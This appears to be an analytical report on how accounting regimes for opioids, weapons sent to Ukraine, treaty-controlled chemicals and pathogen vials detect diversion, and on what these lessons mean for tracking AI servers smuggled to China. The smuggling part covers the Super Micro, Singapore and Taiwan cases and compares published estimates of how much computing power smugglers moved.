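The argument for punishing concealment more heavily than loss rests on incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. Suppose a holder who reports a loss faces a penalty R in fines and embarrassment, while one who hides it faces a penalty C if caught, which happens with probability p. Hiding the loss carries the smaller expected penalty whenever p × C is less than R. If p is 5%, C has to be more than 20 times R to make reporting the better choice, so doubling the fine for concealment would make little difference.

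A holder who hides a loss of nuclear material probably has a low chance of being exposed. Even if the police recover a fifth of what thieves take, they still have to trace it to a particular plant and show that its managers knew. In the Mayak case, they have not traced the material to the plant to Russia's satisfaction. Regulators can raise the chance of exposure with independent counts, and they can encourage prompt reports by waiving fines for them. The NRC imposed and then waived penalties on 20 institutions in the 18 months before the Center's article, which would fit such a policy if those institutions had reported promptly. Some penalty for carelessness has to remain, or holders would have less reason to guard the material, but a holder who reports within days should pay far less than one who waits for the police to find it.

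## How well does accounting work for drugs, weapons, chemicals and pathogens?

In the United States, anyone who stocks controlled medicines must take a full inventory at least every two years, with an exact count for the most tightly restricted ones, such as oxycodone and fentanyl. They must also notify the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in writing within one business day of discovering a theft or significant loss.

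These rules are part of what the DEA calls a closed system of distribution. Every importer, manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy, hospital and doctor that handles the drugs must register with the DEA and keep its own books, which DEA investigators can inspect. But the Justice Department's inspector general concluded in *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) that the DEA had been slow to respond to the rise in opioid diversion since 2000 and had made poor use of its data.

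### The opioid shipments in ARCOS

Manufacturers and distributors also report their transactions to a DEA database called the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). When a manufacturer sells to a distributor, both report the sale, so the DEA has two records to compare. Pharmacies don't file with ARCOS, so when a distributor sells to a pharmacy, the DEA has only the distributor's report.

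A second record from the pharmacies would have done little against opioid diversion, because much of that diversion left no shortage. The DEA told the inspector general that people were diverting OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, through fraudulent prescriptions, over-prescribing, theft, illegal sales and visits to one doctor after another. If a pharmacy dispenses 1,000 tablets against forged prescriptions, its books show 1,000 tablets dispensed and its shelves hold 1,000 fewer, so the inventory difference is zero.

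ARCOS could reveal a buyer whose purchases made no sense. Over two years in the 2000s, distributors shipped nearly nine million tablets of hydrocodone, another opioid, to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, or more than 20,000 tablets per resident. An analyst needed only the sales total and the town's population to notice this.

DOJ OIG puts much of the blame on the data. Some firms reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA often waited a year for complete figures. ARCOS also left out some classes of drugs entirely, including benzodiazepines, sedatives that people often take with opioids. These are real faults, but a year's delay can't explain inaction that lasted for most of a decade, since complete figures for 2005 would still have been useful in 2007.

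The distributors were supposed to provide a separate warning. Federal rules require manufacturers and distributors to report suspicious orders, and in 2008 the DEA set up a database for these reports. But most firms sent them to local DEA offices, which could not upload them. In August 2017, about 1,100 of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had order data in ARCOS, but only eight had reports in the suspicious-order database, according to the inspector general, as quoted in the Southeast Texas Record. When the inspector general asked for the reports held by local offices, the DEA could not find them.

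An opinion article in Drug Topics, a pharmacy trade magazine, argues that the DEA was responsible for acting because nobody else had the complete data. This is fair for pharmacies that split their orders among several distributors, since each distributor saw only its own share. It is a weaker excuse for a distributor that was sending millions of tablets to one small town. The article also overstates what the DEA had when it says the database showed where every pill was dispensed. Records of individual prescriptions are in state databases, and the DEA's access to them varied by state.

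The DEA also set production limits, and it kept raising them. Its 2013 oxycodone quota was more than four times the 2002 quota, and it made no significant cut until 2017. Because the DEA had approved the extra tablets, it was badly placed to find the extra shipments suspicious. From 2013 it also rarely used its strongest power, an order that immediately suspends a registration. The DEA was never required to open an investigation because of a figure in ARCOS, however extreme.

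### Drugs that go missing on the ward

Hospital thefts are smaller, and the thief is usually an employee. Many wards keep opioids in a locked electronic cabinet that logs who took out which drug for which patient. Theft is easier after the drug leaves the cabinet. If the patient needs only half an ampoule, the nurse should discard the rest in front of a witness, and both should sign for it. If the witness signs without watching, the nurse can keep the remainder and the cabinet's count will still be correct. Leonid Smirnov exploited a similar gap at Luch, where the accounts allowed for losses that nobody else measured.

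A thief can also take the contents and leave the container. David Kwiatkowski, a technician who moved between hospitals in several states, stole syringes of fentanyl, injected himself, and left syringes refilled with saline in their place. He had hepatitis C and infected dozens of patients. Staff at Exeter Hospital in New Hampshire noticed the cluster of infections in 2012, and a court sentenced him to 39 years in prison in 2013. Counting the syringes would not have exposed him, but testing their contents might have, as might comparing the amounts he handled with those handled by colleagues on similar shifts.

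### Weapons sent to Ukraine

The United States continues to account for weapons after the buyer receives them, whereas its drug accounting mostly ends at the pharmacy. The Defense Department monitors weapons transferred through government programmes, and the State Department checks those that companies sell directly. The strictest rules, known as enhanced end-use monitoring, apply to 21 types of equipment that are especially sensitive or easy to divert. Ukraine has received eight of these types, including Stinger and Javelin missiles, according to USAID OIG's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026).

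The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, part of the Defense Department, keeps a database of serial numbers supplied by the American armed forces. A military office at the embassy in the receiving country checks these numbers against the equipment. Staff should first check an item within 90 days of its entry in the database, then at least every 365 days. An item that misses either deadline becomes "delinquent". DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) explains that staff who learn of an unauthorised use or transfer must report it as a potential violation.

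This system broke down when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The embassy in Kyiv closed, and for several months American staff checked none of the thousands of missiles arriving in Ukraine. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps 'delinquent' tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024) reports that by June 2023, checks were overdue on just over $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of closely monitored equipment. An overdue check does not mean that a weapon is missing, and Task & Purpose points out that the Defense Department's inspector general had not examined whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

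DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the overdue share fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, when the overdue items were worth $200 million. These percentages do not quite fit the inspector general's other figures. The total number of items rose by 63.8% and the number overdue fell by 73.2%, which would reduce a 60% share to about 10%. One percentage may be a share of value and the other a share of items. By value alone, the overdue share fell from 59% to about 8%.

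Most of the improvement came from allowing the Ukrainian armed forces, since late 2022, to report their own inventories. By 2024 they were submitting lists of serial numbers every quarter, and the American office compared each list with the database. It found items in the database that nobody had counted since 2022, and items in Ukraine that were missing from the database, including night-vision devices from American stocks.

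The overdue rate could fall without anyone seeing the weapons, because when Ukraine reported a missile as fired, lost or destroyed, the Americans marked it inactive and took it off the overdue list. That is reasonable in a war, when missiles are expected to be used. But the only record that a particular missile was fired comes from the army that had it, and in 2022 and 2023 that army did not track the use of Javelins and Stingers by serial number. Two-thirds of the items overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and nobody had ever inventoried 91% of those. The inspector general and the embassy office thought that Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of them. This is the most likely explanation, but there are no records to confirm it for each item.

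Ukraine's forces had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended that later turned up in their own stocks. These seem to be honest mistakes, because a thief would be unlikely to put the goods back on the list. But they show that a unit could write off a missile it still had and that the Americans would accept the entry. If someone then sold the missile, the next inventory would still match the database.

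As of the end of June 2026, US European Command had found no credible evidence that anyone had illicitly diverted or misused American weapons in Ukraine. According to USAID OIG, this excludes weapons captured in battle, which Ukraine reports separately. Excluding them makes sense for judging Ukraine's honesty, but a captured missile is still in unauthorised hands. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because American inspectors can't get near the front, where most of the weapons are in use and where it would be easiest to pass off a theft as a combat loss.

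Checks are also missed for reasons other than war. In Israel, the US Defense Department had records for 69% of closely monitored equipment before the war in Gaza and 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News (2025). The Dayton Daily News describes the 44% as a share of the articles available for inspection, so equipment that inspectors could not reach does not explain the gap. Auditors attributed the gap partly to a shortage of staff. The earlier figure may matter more, because almost a third of the equipment was already missing from the records when Israel, a close ally, was much calmer.

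### Weapons passed on by allies

The worst gaps in the Ukrainian records involved American weapons that other countries had bought and then donated. The State Department has to approve each transfer and the Defense Department has to account for the weapons afterwards, but the two had no agreement about who would tell whom. Some donor governments dealt directly with the State Department and left out the American military office in their own capital. DoD OIG interviewed 13 of those offices. Nine said they had no part in the decisions, and only two said they consistently heard about shipments. The State Department used to send its approvals to the agency that runs the database, but stopped because the approvals introduced errors.

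In a sample of 175 donated items, 52 had no inventory data, and database staff entered another 50 only after the weapons or late paperwork had arrived. Only one of the 50 donated Stingers in the sample had a record of an initial inventory. Records were far better for weapons sent directly from American stocks once the armed forces began sending serial numbers ahead of each shipment. Staff entered 137 of 141 sampled items within 45 days of transfer, including 100 within a week.

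The two samples cover different periods, and the one for donated weapons includes the chaos of early 2022. A sample limited to the 11 months from April 2023 gives a fairer comparison. Allies had donated only 32 of the 173 items in that sample, but all seven items that the inspector general listed as having no inventory information were among those 32.

The records could also list weapons that had never arrived. In September 2023 staff added a batch of Stingers and their launching grips to Ukraine's list because the State Department had approved the donation. Eight months later 99% of the batch still had no inventory data, and an American officer in the donor country believed that the weapons had never left. If so, an investigator searching for them in Ukraine would have been investigating a theft that had not happened. An approval only permits shipment, so it should not be recorded as a receipt.

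### Chemicals that two governments count differently

For chemicals, the second record comes from another government. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in three schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, says on its page *Controlled Chemicals* that Schedule 1 covers chemicals that people have used or could easily use as weapons and that have few or no other uses. Schedules 2 and 3 include many weapon ingredients that also have ordinary industrial uses, so companies trade them in large amounts.

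Every year each government adds up its companies' trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals and declares how much of each chemical it exported to and imported from every other country. The OPCW's staff then compare the declarations. If country A declares exporting 100 tonnes to country B, B should declare importing 100 tonnes from A. A "transfer discrepancy" arises when the two figures differ by more than a set threshold, or when one country declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing.

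Governments declared 1,603 transfers of chemicals scheduled under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) for 2019. Of the 817 transfers above the threshold, 581 (71%) showed discrepancies. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports that the discrepancies involved 92 countries and that the rates in earlier years were similar.

That is a discrepancy rate of 71%, which makes the comparison almost useless as an alarm. Even if every diversion caused a discrepancy, finding a discrepancy would make diversion only 1.4 times as likely (1 divided by 0.71). If one transfer in 500 involved a diversion, the chance for a transfer with a discrepancy would rise from 0.2% to 0.28%. An alarm with the 5% false alarm rate that nuclear inspectors use could raise that chance to almost 4%.

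Declared exports and imports can disagree even when everyone is honest. Suppose a ship leaves country A in December with 50 tonnes and reaches country B in January. A's declared exports will exceed B's declared imports by 50 tonnes in the first year and fall short by 50 tonnes in the second. If cargo goes from A to C through a port in B, and A names B as the destination while C names A as the origin, one shipment produces two discrepancies. Companies may also fail to declare a mixture because they don't realise it contains a listed chemical.

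Customs officers with the invoices could probably resolve most of these discrepancies quickly, but the OPCW's staff can't, because the declarations contain only annual national totals. They have to ask the governments concerned, and guidance from the OPCW (2022) explains how a government should look for the cause and report it on a reply form. Each government therefore investigates its own figure. This is sensible for clerical errors, since nobody else has the company records, but it also means that a government secretly buying the chemicals would be investigating itself.

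The threshold also hides real losses, because the exporter's and importer's figures for Schedule 3 chemicals can differ by up to 30 tonnes a year without counting as a discrepancy. A shipment that neither government declares creates no discrepancy either.

### The vials at Fort Detrick

Unlike most of the cases so far, the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland had more material than its records showed. In 2008 one of its scientists, Bruce Ivins, killed himself while the FBI was investigating him for the anthrax letters of 2001. Officials then looked more closely at the laboratory's records. A spot check in January 2009 found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box that should have held 16, and the laboratory suspended most of its research to count everything. Discover Magazine reported that the count could take up to three months.

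The laboratory kept its own database, in which each scientist was responsible for particular samples. Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs* quotes a memo in which the laboratory's commander attributed earlier omissions to accounting errors, transcription errors and samples that nobody had reassigned when an employee left. He thought it very likely that there were more omissions.

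CIDRAP's *Army lab inventoried, suspected plague in Libya, food safety bill advances* (2009) reports that staff at an Army lab searched 335 refrigerators and freezers and found more than 9,200 vials that were not in the records. CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab* describes this as a 13% overage, which implies that the database listed about 70,000 vials. Most of the extra vials came from scientists who had retired or left since 1943, and some held blood serum from Korean War patients.

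An inspector sampling from the database would have missed all of the unlisted vials. To find them, the inspector has to pick vials from the freezer and look for them in the records. The sampling rule that nuclear inspectors use works in either direction, but neither check replaces the other.

The stocktaking also could not show how many unrecorded vials were already gone. As with the surplus plutonium at Cadarache, an insider could have taken some without causing a shortage against the records.

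Even a perfect inventory of vials would do little to reveal whether someone had stolen a pathogen. The balance equation assumes that a stock changes only when something enters or leaves, but bacteria multiply. A thief can take a thousandth of a millilitre from a vial, return the vial to the freezer looking the same, and grow the sample elsewhere. If the bacteria double every half hour, the sample will grow about a millionfold in ten hours. Accountants can't correct for this growth as they do for the decay of plutonium, because growth depends on whether somebody feeds the culture.

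The anthrax letters fit this pattern. The FBI concluded that the spores descended from a flask Ivins was responsible for, although a later National Academy of Sciences review found the genetic evidence consistent with this but not conclusive. If the FBI was right, someone authorized to use the flask grew the material for the letters from it without any vial having to go missing.

Counting vials can still reveal that an outsider has taken a whole box, and it lets investigators see which laboratories held a particular strain. It works better for toxins such as ricin than for pathogens, because toxins do not reproduce. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must report a theft or loss to federal regulators immediately, but they can do so only if somebody notices it. Against an insider, controls on who can enter the room and whether they work there alone probably matter more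 than counting.

### Comparing the four

| | Can people count the goods exactly? | Is there an independent second record? | Who compares the records? | What must happen after a mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | Tablets yes; the contents of a syringe only by testing | Between manufacturers and distributors, but not for sales to pharmacies | The DEA, often a year late | Holders must report a loss within a day; the DEA had no duty to act on ARCOS data |
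| Weapons (US, sent to Ukraine) | Yes, by serial number, until someone fires them | Yes for American shipments, often not for donations from allies | A small embassy office and the database staff | Staff must report unauthorised transfers; an uncounted item becomes overdue |
| Chemicals (treaty) | No, and the declarations give only national totals | Yes, from the other government | OPCW staff, every year | The governments look for the cause and reply |
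| Pathogens (Fort Detrick) | Vials yes, organisms no | None for samples that a laboratory grows itself | Mostly the laboratory's own staff | The laboratory must report a loss; here a surplus led to a full count |

Accounting can fail even when goods are easy to count, as it did with opioid tablets. It can also fail when there is a second record to check against. The chemical regime has one for every declared transfer, but the two records disagree for most of the larger transfers. The clearest improvement in any of the four categories was for weapons in Ukraine, where the Americans got a regular second list, had staff to compare it with the first, and could follow up each difference by serial number. But the second list came from the holder of the weapons, and the staff had few ways to test it.

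The four regimes are weakest on the duty to act. Three require the holder to report a loss or an unauthorised transfer, but none sets a level of mismatch at which an outside body must investigate. The general reluctance to report bad news makes this worse, but the DEA's failure with ARCOS was different, because the government already had the distributors' reports of the shipments.

### What carries over to servers and chips

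AI hardware is more like the missiles than like the other goods, because it has serial numbers and is valuable enough to justify tracking each unit. The American programme monitors individual Stinger grips worth about $14,000 each, less than the price of a leading AI chip.

Chips should in some respects be easier to account for than weapons. A data centre stays in one place, and an inspector can visit it without going near a front line. Ukraine cannot return a missile it has fired, but using a chip doesn't destroy it, so a buyer who claims that 500 chips have failed can reasonably be asked to hand them over. Requiring the return of each failed chip, and a check of its serial number, before it is written off would close the gap that the 421 wrongly listed items revealed.

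Sending serial numbers ahead of the goods is the practice most worth copying. If a seller files the numbers with someone outside the company before dispatch, and the buyer separately reports the numbers that arrive, comparing the two lists reveals a missing server within weeks. Resale is the equivalent of an ally's donation, and the Ukrainian records suggest that the accounts would fail there first. The person who approves a resale has to tell the person who keeps the list, who should record the transfer only after the new holder confirms delivery.

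The chemical declarations show the risk of relying on national trade figures to detect diverted servers. Servers often pass through several countries, and annual totals for those routes would probably disagree for reasons unrelated to diversion, making a real diversion hard to pick out. Matching individual serial numbers avoids most of this problem, since a server that leaves in December and arrives in January has the same serial number in both years' records.

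ARCOS is the closest precedent for a central record of sales, including any record of chip sales reported to BIS. Its main lesson is that someone has to compare each buyer's purchases with what that buyer could plausibly use. A newly founded company that orders 2,000 servers but has no data centre is comparable to the pharmacy in Kermit. A regulator could require its staff to visit any buyer whose unexplained purchases exceed a set level. The DEA never had such a rule for pharmacies.

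Chip companies may also have unrecorded stock, as Fort Detrick did, because some test units, demonstration machines, spares and replacements for faulty parts may never enter the sales records. Part of any audit should therefore start with the machines in the racks and storerooms and check them against the records.

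## How are AI servers diverted, and in what numbers?

Most of the AI servers that American prosecutors believe reached China left the manufacturer in an ordinary, invoiced sale. The buyer was in a country where the sale was legal and declared that it would use the servers itself. It then sent them on, often after buying them with the Chinese customer's money. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides the route into four stages: buying the chips, getting past customs, leaving port, and passing through other countries.

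The simplest method is to buy chips inside the United States, which requires no licence, and export them under a false description. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, admitted smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that he had bought from a supplier in North Carolina. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes his company as a shell with almost no assets that received more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China. The shipping papers described the chips as adapter modules and similar goods. Investigators stopped about $100 million worth of chips before they left the country.

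The table follows a typical diverted server through the books of everyone who handles it.

| Who keeps the record | What the record shows | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips sold to a server maker | Yes |
| Server maker | Server delivered to a buyer, who will use it | The delivery is real, the user is false |
| Buyer | Server received and still in stock | It arrived, but has since left |
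| Freight company and customs | Other goods, or another destination | No |
| Chinese customer | Server received | Probably, but American officials can't inspect it |

The first false entry is the user's name, which is false before the servers move, but a stocktake can't expose it. The first discrepancy a stocktake could find is in the buyer's stock records, and only after the servers have gone.

Invoice addresses in sales ledgers are also nearly useless for locating chips, even when everyone is honest. The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* reports that 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter went to Singapore, while a minister told parliament that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. Companies often pay from one country and install equipment in another, so the gap is not evidence of diversion.

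Customs data also give a poor estimate of how many servers are diverted. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the sales at issue in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and smugglers have good reason to leave them out.

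### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations.

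According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang got executives at a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there.

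Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, a sales total that news reports often misstate as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors directly tie at least $510 million to China, for servers diverted in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went there but give no total, so the alleged diversion is between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

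Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how they put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had room for its purchases.

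Prosecutors say the defendants filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, because the company's auditors still expected to see servers there. The defendants allegedly showed some of the dummies to the auditors in August 2025 and used some of the same ones for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, the warehouse's surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, then sticking them on the dummies and their boxes.

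If the dummies had the right labels, an inspector could have read every serial number and found an inventory difference of zero. Switching on one machine would probably have exposed them.

By December 2026, Sun was the only one of the three who had admitted anything. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027 and that Chang is still a fugitive. It also repeats reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

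Sun's plea establishes his own part in a conspiracy, but not Liaw's guilt or how many of the servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. The delay followed news of a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro, whose documents might help Liaw's defence, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026).

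Prosecutors have not charged the company. In August its independent directors reported finding no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers. The second finding may be true even if every allegation is, because the purpose of Company-1 was to be a customer that was not banned.

In a 2024 internal inquiry, a board member reviewed 11 of Super Micro's export transactions and found no sign of diversion. Prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then. The sample was small, but a paperwork review of far more transactions might also have found nothing, because the defendants allegedly took care to falsify the paperwork.

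### Singapore's charges over Aperia

The Singapore case rests on an allegation that server makers' records named a false end user. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that prosecutors accuse three Aperia Group executives of telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Prosecutors charged three Aperia companies in July 2026, along with a separate firm, Luxuriate Your Life, whose controller allegedly made similar claims to Super Micro.

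In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over purchases from Aperia. Two companies connected with him bought 917 servers in 41 deals between May 2024 and February 2025. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values them at more than $100 million and reports that the authorities do not claim every server contained Nvidia chips. Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027. The servers in the wider investigation went on to Malaysia, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that investigators have not found that they reached China.

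Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors have to prove that somebody lied to a supplier or handled the proceeds. Even that is difficult to prove from one country. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement mainly about another buyer, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs explains that police could not rely on companies' declarations and needed records from the servers' countries of origin and final destination. The ministry complains that Super Micro gave limited cooperation, but the company told Mint, in *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, that it had been responsive.

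### Taiwan's prosecutions

The Taiwanese case is far smaller, but it shows how a site visit can fail before delivery. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted eight people, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), though Bloomberg reports nine. Those indicted include a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and employees of Super Micro.

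Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary requires an in-person audit for any sale of eight or more servers. Flying Tiger wanted to buy 130, each containing Nvidia's B300 chips. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that the company allegedly passed off a data centre's price quote as a lease. Staff from Nvidia and Super Micro visited the data centre on 10 September 2025. Prosecutors say that the Nvidia manager knew Flying Tiger had not rented enough space and hid this from the colleagues doing the check.

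Super Micro had not yet delivered any servers, so the visitors had none to count and could only judge whether the buyer had somewhere to put them. According to *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, 74 servers then went to two Chinese customers, some directly and others through Indonesia or Japan. The authorities seized the other 56.

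Taiwan's coast guard found the scheme by chance while investigating drug smuggling, according to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤*. The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip. Neither first warning came from a seller's inventory, which is what one would expect if the inventories balanced.

These are also allegations, and the charges are forgery and breach of trust. The Nvidia manager told the court that many of the decisions were not his to make. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia investigated and found no indication that he knew of any diversion.

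Sellers' checks do sometimes work. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an order for 750 servers, worth $170 million, that three business partners allegedly placed in 2023 using fake buyers in Thailand. The order fell through because of one company's compliance controls. Most failed orders presumably never reach court, so court cases may understate how often such checks work.

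### Counting from the export side

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of the total. The research group estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers use over the internet.

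Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and be sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the flow at both points. This is a little like comparing a shipper's figure with a receiver's, but both figures are rough estimates.

The first method starts from a list of known cases, mostly from indictments and newspaper investigations. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up almost 90% of the H100-equivalent total. Super Micro accounts for 141,000, and chips that appear to be missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing, account for another 111,000.

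Epoch AI then discounts the list, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived. For example, it counts between half and all of the Super Micro sales, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then divides the total by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become public. Its model repeats this calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, giving a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

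The detection rate does most of the work. Its median is about 25%, so the median result implies that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents survive the discounts:

130,000 ÷ 25% ≈ 530,000

If only 10% of smuggling has come to light, the same 130,000 implies 1.3 million. If 80% has, it implies about 165,000. Those two results are close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval, so uncertainty about this one input could produce nearly all of the range by itself. (The text of the report gives the range for the detection rate as 10 to 80%, and a note gives 10 to 60%.)

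Nobody has measured what share of AI chip smuggling authorities detect. Epoch AI uses estimates that they detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that these fit better than drug seizure rates because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the detection rate probably also depends on the size of the scheme. A $2.5 billion scheme involves more invoices, warehouses and potential informants than a suitcase of chips. If investigators have already found the biggest schemes, multiplying the known quantity by four, as a 25% detection rate implies, overestimates the total.

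Epoch AI also says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, but this claim is too strong. Its export-side interval goes down to 180,000, and a lognormal curve (a bell curve with a long right tail) fitted to that interval gives about a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

### Counting from the Chinese side

The second method is to multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so the sellers can advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11.

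For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each handled between 204 and 12,000 smuggled chips. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that only 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, which raises the estimate to about 146,000. The full model's estimate is higher still because a few very large sellers raise the average.

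For the two years combined, this side gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two sides' estimates are consistent, but intervals this wide would overlap even if one median were double the other. The two sides also share some evidence, since several cases appear on both lists. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two sides. This narrows the final interval as though their errors were largely independent, so the interval is probably too narrow.

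Serial numbers could give a better estimate of the detection rate than a figure borrowed from tax evasion. Suppose investigators recorded the serial numbers of 100 smuggled chips on sale in China and found that 25 belonged to servers in already known schemes. If those 100 chips were typical, the detection rate would be about 25%.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an earlier estimate for 2024 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, extended it to 2025. The table gives medians and 90% intervals as Epoch AI reports them. The two yearly medians do not add up to the total because the distributions are skewed.

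| Period and source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
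| Both years, Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. The Super Micro indictment and reporting from Chinese markets both support this view.

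The similar chip counts confirm one another less than they seem to, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates share the error. Epoch AI dates Zakaria's estimate to April 2025, which would make most of its 2025 figure a forecast. Even so, Zakaria's interval is narrower than the one Epoch AI produced after the year had ended.

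### What Nvidia's half of one percent measures

Nvidia considers diversion insignificant and has put it at under 0.5%. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, used to say he had seen no evidence of chip smuggling, though the company softened its tone as prosecutors brought more cases. Nvidia also argues that smuggled systems are a bad purchase because it doesn't service or support them. Buyers in China seem to disagree, since Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

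Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, six times Nvidia's figure. Both could be right if Nvidia's figure covers only confirmed diversion. Epoch AI's 3% implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Prosecutors tie $510 million of servers directly to China, a fifth of the Super Micro sales. By Epoch AI's conversion, those servers equal about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.13% of the world stock. Adding Hsu's chips hardly changes this share, so a count of well-documented cases would be well under 0.5%.

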